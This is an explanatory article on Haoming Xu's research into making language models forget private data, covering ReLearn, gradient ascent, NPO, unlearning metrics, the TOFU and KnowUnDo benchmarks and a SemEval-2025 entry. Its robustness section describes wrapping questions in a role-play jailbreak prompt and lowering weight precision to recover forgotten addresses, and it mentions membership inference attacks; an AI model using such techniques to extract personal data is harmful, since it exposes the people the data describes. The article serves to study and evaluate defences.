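# Haoming Xu's research on removing knowledge from language models: ReLearn, model merging and steering

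## Unlearning by gradient ascent, and the objections to it and to its metrics

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some chosen part of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the chosen part is usually private or copyrighted text. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing, and they memorise some passages outright. Privacy laws in Europe and California give people the right to demand that their data be deleted. But deleting a document from a training archive doesn't remove its traces from the model's weights, and training a new model for every request would cost far too much.

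Haoming Xu has been a master's student in the College of Software at Zhejiang University since 2025, after a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Harbin Institute of Technology, and publishes with Zhejiang's ZJUNLP group. Xu co-wrote three papers in 2025 on removing or overriding what a language model knows. The first, presented at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, introduces an unlearning method called ReLearn. The second describes a system that came second in the unlearning task of SemEval-2025, a language-processing competition. The third presents EasyEdit2, a toolkit for steering a model's output while it runs. In January 2026 Xu turned to how robust a model's beliefs are. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% when misleading context was added to 995 questions that a model had answered correctly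 thirty times out of thirty.

### What an unlearned model should do

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states the problem as most of the field does. The training data is split into a forget set $D_f$, the question-and-answer pairs whose content the model should lose, and a retain set $D_r$, whose content it should keep. The vanilla model, before unlearning, has learned both. After unlearning, the model should no longer give the forget set's answers, but it should still give the retain set's answers and write and reason as well as before. Ideally, it would behave exactly like a retrained model, which is one trained from scratch on everything except $D_f$.

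That ideal is hard to check outside artificial benchmarks such as TOFU, which has twenty questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. No model can have learned about these authors elsewhere, so researchers can fine-tune a second copy without a tenth of them and use it as the reference. *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* points out that in realistic settings the check is impractical, because retraining a reference requires access to the original training configuration.

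The working definition of unlearning is also weaker than the ideal. It requires only that the model not give the forget set's answer, so a page of gibberish satisfies it. A retrained model, asked for the e-mail address of a person who wasn't in its training data, would probably answer "I don't know" or give a plausible made-up address, in good English either way. Much of the argument over gradient ascent comes from this difference.

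### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent (GA) runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. Written as something to minimise, its objective is

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. The hope is that climbing back up the loss undoes what training did on the way down.

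Gradient ascent does make a model forget, but only briefly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) traced its later failure in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand improves the objective exactly as much as cutting it from one in ten to one in a hundred. The gradient therefore doesn't fade once the model has lost an answer, and each further step moves the weights about as far as the last. When Zhang and colleagues had a model forget 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, forgetting was at its best by the sixth gradient step. It then deteriorated, together with the model's general usefulness, until the output was gibberish. Stopping early would help, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain gradient ascent out of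 its comparison of fourteen methods as "a degenerate boundary case, not a method", because the objective has no stationary point and the model ends up producing noise.

Zhang and colleagues proposed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) as the repair. It comes from preference optimization, a way of training on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats each forget-set answer as a dispreferred one:

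$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the vanilla model and $\beta$ a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of GA multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

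which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Take $\beta=1$. Once an answer's probability has dropped to a hundredth of what it was, $W$ is about 0.02 and training on that answer has all but stopped. With $\beta=0.1$ the weight at the same point is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. In a simplified setting (logistic regression) Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under GA, and only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

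Neither loss mentions what the model should keep. Researchers therefore usually add one of two terms, both computed on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GDR}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad L_{\text{KLR}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

$L_{\text{GDR}}$ uses ordinary gradient descent to keep training the model on the retain set's correct answers. $L_{\text{KLR}}$ uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model's predictions close to those of the vanilla model. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of $L_{\text{GDR}}$ from 0 to 2, forgetting also improved, but it worsened again between 2 and 5. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the particular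 facts, so the model gives wrong but well-formed answers, much as a retrained model would.

### The probability seesaw

Xu and colleagues classify both GA and NPO as reverse optimization and object to both for the same reason. A model's next-token probabilities sum to one, so lowering one token's probability must raise others, and neither forget loss specifies which. They call this the "probability seesaw" and describe it in two steps, based on plots of the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning.

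In Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, the token distribution before unlearning had several peaks, so suppressing the top token at first promotes the runner-up. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3. If training drives the target to zero and leaves the rest in proportion, the runner-up rises to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is higher than the target's original probability. If the runner-up also leads to the information being removed, the model still reveals it. Further training then pushes down the new top token and the one after it until, according to Xu and colleagues, the probability is scattered over random tokens. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, had a single peak in the plotted example, so it skips the intermediate stage. With 0.97 on the target and the remaining 0.03 spread across the vocabulary, there is no real runner-up, and removing the peak only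 amplifies the noise.

The first step has good outside support. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a small Llama model forget a tenth of TOFU, then asked it what language one of the invented authors writes in. The original answer was a full sentence naming English, and the unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English." Li and colleagues call the mechanism the squeezing effect. The lost probability moves to responses that were already likely, which in a well-trained language model tend to be paraphrases. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that the suppressed probability may move to a synonym and leave the model as certain as before.

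The second step is weaker. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives nearly the opposite for gradient ascent. Each update moves probability from unlikely outputs to the most likely remaining one, and the effect grows stronger as the penalised output becomes less likely. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) plots next-token probabilities for a TOFU question after gradient ascent and reports 0.93 on a single token, with the model printing "the the the". The ReLearn paper's own example of GA output, the word "at" repeated over and over, has a perplexity of 1.22, or an average probability of about 0.82 per token. The model therefore assigns high probability to its nonsense output. "Random" seems to describe the choice of token better than the shape of the distribution, at least once a loop has begun.

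Reverse optimization alone doesn't necessarily cause the collapse either. Xu and colleagues based their analyses of the seesaw on GA and NPO with the descent term, a large learning rate and SURE, an add-on that changes only the parts of the network most relevant to forgetting. In their main results on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of private facts generated by GPT-4, NPO with the KL term and without SURE kept a fluency of 4.65 out of 5 on the forget set, though it retained only 35% of what it should have. When Zhai and colleagues used NPO to make the same Llama model forget 5% of TOFU, fluency fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. Gradient ascent did not ruin the model in that test either, but it barely made the model forget, lowering the exact-memorization score only from 0.999 to 0.92. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar ranking on another benchmark, with limited forgetting from GA and its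 variants, and more forgetting but often worse retention from NPO. Careful tuning seems less likely to fix the seesaw's other problem, leakage through the runner-up.

### Why ROUGE-L and perplexity mislead

Researchers could report success with such models partly because of the metrics they used. ROUGE-L recall finds the longest run of words, in order but not necessarily adjacent, that an output shares with the reference answer, and divides its length by the length of the reference. A low score on the forget set is supposed to mean that the model has forgotten. But ROUGE-L counts every word the same, whether it is "the" or part of a home address, so a model can lower its score by being brief or changing the phrasing. The answer "She mainly writes in English" lowered ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20 while still revealing the information meant to be forgotten. Li and colleagues also show a model that,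 after gradient ascent, answers every part of a question with "always always always always" and gets a perfect forgetting score of 0.00 on ROUGE-L, on probability and on TOFU's truth ratio.

Perplexity is meant to detect that kind of damage. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it equals 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less predictable. Fluent text often has low perplexity, but so does repetitive text, because after a few dozen repeats of "at" the model gives another "at" a high probability.

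Comparing outputs with one fixed reference also causes problems for metrics other than ROUGE-L. TOFU's forget quality, the statistical test of whether an unlearned model resembles the retrained one, relies on likelihoods over a set of paraphrased answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues report in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that this test is highly sensitive to the choice of those answers. They argue for directly measuring how closely the unlearned model matches one trained on the retain set alone.

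### KFR, KRR and the Linguistic Score

Xu and colleagues instead wanted the model to give a relevant, readable answer without the information it was meant to forget, and they designed three measures to assess this.

The Knowledge Forgetting Rate (KFR) and Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) start from entities, meaning names, addresses, dates and other key terms. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, extracts them from the reference answer and from the model's output, leaving out any that already stand in the question. The entity coverage of example $i$ is then

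$$E_i=\frac{|\text{entities in the reference}\,\cap\,\text{entities in the output}|}{|\text{entities in the reference}|},$$

with a similarity measure to match small differences in wording. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares the output with the reference. KFR is the share of forget-set examples where $E_i<0.3$ *or* the second model finds a contradiction. KRR is the share of retain-set examples where $E_i>0.3$ *and* it finds none.

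The threshold is lenient for both forgetting and retention. If a reference answer contains four entities and the output reveals one, coverage is 0.25 and the example counts as forgotten, even if that entity is the e-mail address. On the retain side, an answer that keeps two of five entities passes. Because KFR joins its conditions with "or", an output that repeats the whole address but contradicts the reference on another point would also count as forgotten.

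The Linguistic Score (LS) is meant to measure the quality of the language. Xu and colleagues borrowed two vocabulary statistics from research on the speech of Alzheimer's patients. For a text of $N$ words, with $V$ distinct words of which $V_1$ occur only once, they are

$$\text{BI}=N^{V^{-0.165}},\qquad \text{HS}=\frac{100\log N}{1-V_1/V}.$$

Brunet's Index (BI) falls as vocabulary becomes more varied, and Honoré's statistic (HS) rises. LS combines them with perplexity (PPL) as a harmonic mean, after squeezing each into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

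$$\text{LS}=\text{HM}\big(\sigma(-\log \text{PPL}),\ \sigma(-\log \text{BI}),\ \sigma(\log \text{HS})\big).$$

Xu and colleagues show three answers to a KnowUnDo question about how fans can contact Priya Gupta, an invented writer. Before unlearning, the model gives her e-mail address, street address and city. After gradient ascent, it repeats "at" until it reaches the 128-token limit. After ReLearn, which trains the model to give harmless answers instead, it advises fans to "explore established communication channels typically associated with such individuals".

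| Answer | Secret entities given | Forgotten? | PPL | BI | HS | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla: e-mail, street, city | 3 of 3 | no | 7.43 | 8.34 | 1331.35 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent: "at at at" | 0 of 3 | yes | 1.22 | 128.0 | 441.09 | 0.02 |
| ReLearn: polite and vague | 0 of 3 | yes | 46.74 | 6.64 | 2215.00 | 0.05 |

"At at at" and the polite sentence get the same KFR score because neither contains any of the three entities. Perplexity ranks the gibberish first and the polite sentence last. LS and the ratings of fluency and relevance that Xu and colleagues also collected from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, therefore have to distinguish the two.

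The last column follows from a simplification that the paper does not spell out. With natural logarithms, which fit its printed scores, $\sigma(-\log x)$ is just $1/(1+x)$ and $\sigma(\log x)$ is $1/(1+1/x)$. A harmonic mean of three numbers is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so

$$\text{LS}=\frac{3}{3+\text{PPL}+\text{BI}+1/\text{HS}}.$$

For the vanilla answer that is 3/(3 + 7.43 + 8.34 + 0.0008), or 0.16. Honoré's statistic (HS) hardly affects the result. It runs into the hundreds for any text of more than a few words, so its reciprocal adds a few thousandths at most to a denominator that is never below 5. In practice, LS is a blend of perplexity and Brunet's Index (BI). BI helps lower the score of the gibberish, which repeats one word 128 times and so has a BI of exactly 128. When text does not repeat itself, differences in score come mostly from perplexity, and a fluent but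 unexpected sentence like ReLearn's gets a third of the vanilla model's score.

That can make LS rank models in the wrong order. In Xu and colleagues' results for Gemma, gradient ascent with the KL term has a better LS on the forget set than ReLearn (0.13 versus 0.08), but its GPT-4o fluency rating is 1.04 out of 5, close to the worst possible, while ReLearn's is 4.87.

LS also cannot exceed 0.6, whatever the base of the logarithm, because neither perplexity nor Brunet's Index can be less than 1. Yet Cong and colleagues, who adopt KFR, KRR and LS from the ReLearn paper, report an LS of 0.73 for their own method and 0.70 and 0.72 for two others. They must have computed something other than the published formula, so their LS scores are not comparable with those in the ReLearn paper.

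HS is undefined when every word in a text occurs exactly once, because then $V_1=V$ and the denominator is zero. This is common in one-sentence answers. The printed values suggest that the code avoids the problem with an adjustment the paper doesn't mention. For 128 repeats of "at", the published formula gives 485.2, but the paper prints 441.09, which is what a denominator of $1.1-V_1/V$ would produce. The discrepancy matters little because HS barely affects LS.

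A bigger limitation of KFR is that it judges only a sampled answer of at most 128 tokens to a given question, not the model's weights. To test whether the choice of judge matters, Cong and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, check the same outputs for leaks. It rated 88% of the forget set as forgotten under their method, compared with 89% by KFR. This agreement supports KFR's judgments of the outputs, but the second judge also counted refusals and generic non-answers as forgetting. A model that has lost Priya Gupta's address would get the same KFR as one that has only stopped printing it, so finding out whether the address is still in the weights requires a different kind of test.

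## ReLearn: training a model to give harmless answers instead

ReLearn specifies what a model should answer in place of the forgotten answer, which gradient ascent and NPO do not. It uses ordinary training to raise the probability of new answers to the same questions. These answers are relevant and readable but contain no private details. Haoming Xu shares first authorship of the paper equally with Ningyuan Zhao of Xiamen University, and there are eight other authors.

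### Writing the replacement answers

The pipeline starts from a question and answer in the forget set. In the paper's worked example, the question asks for Isabella Marquez's email address, and the answer gives it. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the question in four ways. Given each new question and the original answer, it then writes a deliberately vague reply.

| Variant | New question | Replacement answer, shortened |
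|---|---|---|
| Simple (other wording) | "Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?" | Her e-mail has "a standard address format associated with her name" |
| Contextual (an added setting) | "What is Isabella Marquez's email address for her professional account at XYZ Corporation?" | Try the company's official channels or its directory |
| Noise (typing errors) | "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?" | Write to "a designated electronic correspondence portal" |
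| Logical (another angle) | "What contact information does Isabella Marquez have that includes her email address?" | Details are available "through official channels" |

The vague answers sometimes still contain information. For example, "A standard address format associated with her name" comes close to describing the real address. The contextual variant gives Marquez an employer that the original pair never mentioned, and the reply is written as if that detail were true. For the logical variant, DeepSeek-V3 is instructed to reverse the relationship in the question, so that the effect of X on Y becomes the effect of Y on X. A question about an e-mail address has no such relationship to reverse, so the variant nearly restates the original.

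A language model then checks whether a new answer leaks private information, reasoning step by step before it concludes yes or no. Answers that fail go back for rewriting. The checking prompt treats parents' names, e-mail addresses and home addresses as private, but names, birth dates and awards as public. This distinction suits KnowUnDo, the benchmark Marquez comes from. On TOFU, where the model should forget everything about an author, the same prompt would allow a replacement answer that repeats one of the author's awards.

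Xu and colleagues also cut each replacement answer in two and train the model to complete it, for example by continuing "Isabella Marquez can be reached through" with "conventional electronic communication channels". Otherwise the model might learn to give harmless answers only when someone asks a question. They also mix in an equal amount of general question-and-answer and chatbot data to keep the model from losing unrelated abilities. Halving the general data lowered ROUGE-L on KnowUnDo's retain set from 0.68 to 0.61, while adding a fifth more made almost no difference.

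Writing the training data cost about $0.42 per benchmark. For KnowUnDo, writing the data and training the model took four hours in total. Xu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on one A100 GPU and kept the original weights fixed.

### The loss

The training objective adds three terms with equal weight:

$$L_{\text{ReLearn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \tilde D_f\cup D_g}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+L_{\text{GDR}}+L_{\text{KLR}}.$$

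Here $\tilde D_f$ is the rewritten forget set and $D_g$ is the general data. The first term is the ordinary training loss on both. The other two are the gradient descent and KL terms on the retain set, which are also used with gradient ascent and NPO.

This loss doesn't include the original answer. The answer's probability falls through the same seesaw effect as before, but the training data now determines which continuations become more likely. If training raises the probability of "conventional" to 0.95 after "Isabella Marquez can be reached through", all other continuations, including the start of her address, share the remaining 0.05. However, the loss acts directly only on contexts in the training data, so it doesn't directly affect what the model would write after the first few characters of the address.

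ReLearn trains with both retain terms, while Xu and colleagues gave each version of the older methods, GA and NPO, only one. Some of ReLearn's advantage in retention may therefore come from its heavier retention training and not from the replacement answers.

### Two sets of invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the TOFU benchmark by having GPT-4 write about invented authors whose birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations were fixed beforehand. In a trial without these fixed attributes, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their book titles often contained "echoes" and "whispers". The benchmark has forget sets covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. Xu and colleagues used the largest, which covers 20 authors and 400 questions, and scored 200 forget and 200 retain questions. They did not report forget quality, TOFU's own comparison with a model that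 never saw the forgotten authors, so their TOFU scores don't show how close ReLearn comes to retraining.

The KnowUnDo benchmark divides facts about the same person into those a model should forget and those it should keep. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) invented 60 authors and wrote 510 questions about the authors' parents, e-mail addresses and home addresses, which the model should forget. Another 549 questions cover names, genres, births and awards, which it should keep because the public has a legitimate interest in them. Three of Xu's co-authors also worked on this benchmark. The ReLearn experiments leave out its second part, which covers copyrighted books.

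The benchmarks also test generalisation differently. On KnowUnDo, Xu and colleagues scored the models on a separate validation set. On TOFU, they used the original forget questions. These were in the training data for GA and NPO, but ReLearn's training data contained only rewritten versions.

### Results on Llama and Gemma

The table gives the main results for Llama-2-7b-chat. GDR and KL indicate which retain term was used. GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers to forget-set questions from 1 to 5.

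| Method | KnowUnDo KFR | KnowUnDo KRR | KnowUnDo fluency | TOFU KFR | TOFU KRR | TOFU fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 |
| GA + GDR | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 |
| NPO + GDR + SURE | 0.99 | 0.26 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| NPO + KL | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.65 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 3.76 |
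| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 |

ReLearn forgets somewhat less than NPO with the descent term but retains far more. On TOFU it retains more than the vanilla model, presumably because it trains on the retain set again. KnowUnDo is harder, as expected, since the model must forget a person's address but remember the same person's awards.

Still, by a lenient measure, ReLearn fails to make the model forget the answers to 12% of the KnowUnDo questions and 19% of the TOFU questions. It falls short of the goal Xu and colleagues set in an appendix for personal information, which is "complete suppression" even under attack.

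NPO with the KL term is the version that stays fluent on KnowUnDo, but on both benchmarks it forgets less than ReLearn and retains less than half as much. When Li and colleagues tracked probabilities during training, the probability that had moved to paraphrases stayed there under NPO but later collapsed under gradient ascent.

ReLearn's advantage in retention is also much smaller on Gemma-2-2b-it. On KnowUnDo, it scores 0.86 for forgetting and 0.66 for retention, while NPO with the descent term scores 0.94 and 0.59. The clear difference is in the quality of the answers to forget-set questions, where ReLearn scores 4.87 for fluency and NPO scores 1.85.

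Three volunteers rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one, and they largely agreed with GPT-4o. They gave ReLearn 4.30 for forgetting, 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency. NPO got 4.82, 1.22 and 1.18. Its fluency score is so low that the volunteers must have read one of the collapsed versions of NPO, not the one with the KL term. The vanilla model's forgetting score is printed as 0.00, although the scale starts at 1.

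The relevance ratings from GPT-4o should be interpreted with some care, because ReLearn's training data consists of exactly the kind of answer GPT-4o was told to rate highly. Its instructions describe a good answer as one that acknowledges the question's themes "without necessarily providing a precise or fully detailed response".

The methods barely differ in general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the vanilla model scored 45.2%, ReLearn 44.9%, NPO 44.3% and GA 44.2%. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, ReLearn scored 19.6% and the vanilla model 19.0%, a difference of eight problems. GSM8K requires a written solution, so GA's score of 18.6% shows that a model that answers "at at at" to questions about invented authors can still write coherently about arithmetic. The damage seems concentrated around the forget set and similar questions, which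 is narrower than the loss of "fundamental language generation capabilities" that Xu and colleagues describe.

They also tried using ReLearn to repair a model that NPO had already damaged. Forgetting stayed about the same, and retention and LS improved, but retention remained lower than in a model trained with ReLearn from the start.

### Lower precision and a jailbreak prompt

In their further analyses, Xu and colleagues use the versions of GA and NPO that include the descent term and SURE. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) introduced SURE to keep removed knowledge from returning when a model is quantized, meaning that its weights are stored with fewer bits. Unlearning methods try to change the weights as little as possible, so quantization can round the change away. Larger training steps would produce changes that survive the rounding but would harm the rest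 of the model, so SURE takes large steps only in the parts of the network where the forget loss has a large gradient.

NPO with SURE is a weak baseline on KnowUnDo, where the robustness tests took place. Its retention score is 0.26, compared with 0.45 for plain NPO. SURE's full name includes "Large Learning Rate", but Xu and colleagues ran it at 0.000005, the lowest of the four rates they tried and half the rate they used for plain NPO. They chose rates for the best balance of scores, which is reasonable for the main table, but it meant that the baseline in the numerical precision test lacked the large steps designed to withstand rounding.

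In that test, Xu and colleagues converted the weights from float16 to bfloat16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bfloat16 rounds about eight times more coarsely. KFR fell by 9.7% for GA and 18.2% for NPO, and rose by 1.4% for ReLearn. In one example, the models had to complete a sentence about where an invented man, Sven Eriksson, lives. The GA model repeated "at" in float16 but gave his street and city in bfloat16. In both formats, the ReLearn model placed him in a European city with a rich cultural heritage. That description doesn't reveal the forgotten address, but it does fit Stockholm, where the address was.

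The second test put the question inside a published jailbreak prompt, which uses role-play to get a model to ignore its rules. KFR fell by 5.0% for GA and 9.1% for NPO, and rose by 6.9% for ReLearn. Xu and colleagues conclude that ReLearn maintains and even strengthens the base model's resistance to jailbreaks. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. In their example, the vanilla model gives Priya Gupta's e-mail address both when asked plainly and under the jailbreak prompt, so it wasn't refusing to begin with. The test measures whether forgetting survives a long and unusual introduction to the question. ReLearn's forgetting survived the one introduction tested, while in the example GA and NPO both leaked at least part of the address.

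### Looking inside the network

Xu and colleagues also looked for the forgotten facts in the model's intermediate layers. A readout of this kind usually takes the internal state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and applies the matrix $W_U$ that normally converts the last layer's state into scores for the next token:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The result shows which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. For a prompt about Carlos Rivera's mailing address, the vanilla model's layers produced general words such as "address" and "location", as well as "Colomb", the beginning of the country's name in the answer. ReLearn's middle and later layers produced "located", "address" and "Carlos", but not the answer. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before the 20th layer and "at" replaced it afterwards. The predictions of the vanilla and ReLearn models approached their final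 form gradually, while those of GA and NPO changed abruptly.

Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that ReLearn preserves the model's "knowledge memory" and that reverse optimization disrupts it, which they compare to Alzheimer's disease. The readouts show that ReLearn's output develops more normally through the layers, but they are much weaker evidence that the address is gone. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information a model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes such readouts as correlational. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which Xu and colleagues cite for their readouts, found that the plain version of such readouts systematically favours some tokens over others. ReLearn also trains the model to put harmless words first, so those words would top the list whether the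 address had disappeared or only dropped down the ranking.

The circuit analysis is harder still to interpret. A visualisation tool drew the connections inside each model that contributed more than a set threshold to its prediction. At a threshold of 0.06, the vanilla, GA and NPO models looked similar, while ReLearn had fewer connections from sensitive names and facts. Xu and colleagues infer that ReLearn weakens the model's associations with those entities. At 0.08, the graphs for ReLearn and the vanilla model were empty, while GA and NPO kept some connections tied to the phrasing of the question. But the vanilla model still retains every address, so an empty graph is not evidence of forgetting, and having fewer connections at 0.06 is at best weak evidence of it.

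### A later comparison

In October 2026, Cong and colleagues used ReLearn as a baseline for their method, Decouple to Forget (D2F). They object that ReLearn replaces a whole answer when only a few facts in it are sensitive. D2F breaks the answer into facts, removes the smallest set that would reveal the secret, and has a language model write a new answer from the rest. It then trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one.

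On TOFU, Cong and colleagues report a KFR of 0.92 and a KRR of 0.82 for ReLearn, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for D2F. ReLearn forgets more and retains less than in the original paper. The gap in retained wording is much larger, as Cong and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.47 on the retain set and Xu and colleagues reported 0.98. Both teams list the same learning rate, number of epochs and starting model, and Cong and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their three human raters scored both methods from 1 to 3. They gave ReLearn 2.67 for forgetting and D2F 2.56, but for retention they gave ReLearn only 2.07 and D2F 2.76.

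They also call ReLearn's answers "generic filler", citing a reply about an invented novelist, Elvin Mammadov, that refers to "the individual in question" and "cultural perspectives". The criticism is fair, since both phrases appear in the answer the original paper prints for the same question. The filler comes from the prompt used to generate the training data, which instructs DeepSeek-V3 to stay abstract and avoid "practical or actionable details". The user loses little when the question is about a home address, but an abstract answer about how a novelist contributed to literature leaves out much that was harmless.

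The new robustness tests add little. Cong and colleagues write that ReLearn degrades under the same jailbreak attack, but in their own results its KFR rises from 0.92 to 0.98, and only KRR (0.82 to 0.80) and the ratings of text quality slip a little. D2F loses more retention, falling from 0.92 to 0.76. The changes in KFR also match those in the original paper remarkably closely, although the two teams used different benchmarks:

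| Test | Method | Xu and colleagues, KnowUnDo | Cong and colleagues, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | GA | −9.7% | −10.0% |
| Lower precision | NPO | −18.2% | −17.9% |
| Lower precision | ReLearn | +1.4% | +1.1% |
| Jailbreak | GA | −5.0% | −5.0% |
| Jailbreak | NPO | −9.1% | −9.5% |
| Jailbreak | ReLearn | +6.9% | +6.5% |

For ReLearn on KnowUnDo, Cong and colleagues report the same perplexity and LS as the original paper, at 13.23 and 0.13 on the forget set and 7.18 and 0.17 on the retain set, but different values for KFR and KRR. The same four numbers reappear in their results for a different method on TOFU, so some of the rows are probably not new measurements. The LS column is also unusable because several values exceed the formula's maximum. The comparison is therefore weak as a replication of ReLearn's scores, but its objection to replacing whole answers does not depend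 on these numbers.

### Limitations the authors name

Xu and colleagues say that the need to generate data is an obstacle to using ReLearn at scale. The data costs only about a tenth of a cent per TOFU question, but each new deletion request would need its own rewritten data and another round of training. They also acknowledge that their metrics have limited sensitivity to subtle differences in knowledge, and that they lack a theory of how a model's knowledge reorganises during this kind of training. They do not cover copyrighted text, for which they argue that stopping a model from reproducing passages word for word would not be enough, because it could still produce unauthorised derivative works.

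## The SemEval-2025 system: merging a model that forgets too much with one that forgets too little

Xu's group also entered a competition with a system built on NPO, the method the ReLearn paper criticises. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group trained two versions of a model, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, and merged them into a third. Six of the nine authors, including Xu, contributed equally.

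### The task and its score

The organizers, most of them at Amazon, assembled 1,387 documents of three kinds. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes 393 short stories written by a language model, 589 real biographies from Wikipedia, and 405 biographies of invented people, with birth dates, Social Security numbers, phone numbers, and e-mail and home addresses. About half of each kind belongs to the forget set and half to the retain set. The organizers fine-tuned 7-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model with public training data, until both models had memorised all the documents.

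Teams submitted code, which the organizers ran on the private forget and retain sets before testing the resulting model. This prevented cheating, because a team that had the private sets could train a fresh OLMo on the retain set alone.

For each kind of document, the model had to complete passages, scored by ROUGE-L, and answer questions, scored by exact match. With three kinds of document, two tests and two sets, that makes twelve scores $s_i$. Forget-set scores count as one minus their value, so higher is always better. The task score is the harmonic mean of all twelve:

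$$S_{\text{task}}=\frac{12}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} 1/s_i}.$$

A single zero brings the whole score to zero, so a team can't make up for a ruined retain set with perfect forgetting.

The second component is a membership inference test, which tries to tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. The organizers compared Wikipedia biographies from the forget set with similar biographies that the model had not been shown. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. It starts at 1, because the model has memorised the forget set, and reaches 0.5 when the loss no longer separates the two groups. If unlearning goes further, the forgotten texts become less likely than texts the model never saw. The AUC then drops below 0.5, which also gives the forgotten texts away, because an attacker can simply reverse the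 guess. The score penalises both directions equally:

$$S_{\text{MIA}}=1-2\,\lvert \text{AUC}-0.5\rvert.$$

The final score is the unweighted average of the task score, the membership score and accuracy on MMLU. For the larger model, the organizers excluded entries that scored below 0.371 on MMLU, three quarters of the model's accuracy before unlearning. This rule excluded a team called SHA256, whose final score of 0.711 was higher than the winner's but whose MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275. Plain gradient ascent had a task score of zero but a final score of 0.394, according to figures in Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*. Without the rule, it would have outscored the team in fourth place.

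### Two adapters from one objective

The ZJUKLAB system trains two LoRA adapters on the same weighted sum:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{NPO}}+\beta L_{\text{GDR}}+\gamma L_{\text{KLR}}.$$

NPO lowers the probability of the forget set's answers, and the other two terms protect the retain set. The weights $(\alpha,\beta,\gamma)$ are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the adapter that forgets too much and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for the one that forgets too little, which doubles the KL term's weight. The first adapter also uses half the batch size, and since both train for five epochs, it gets about twice as many updates. Xu and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the extra updates may explain as much of the difference in forgetting as the weights do.

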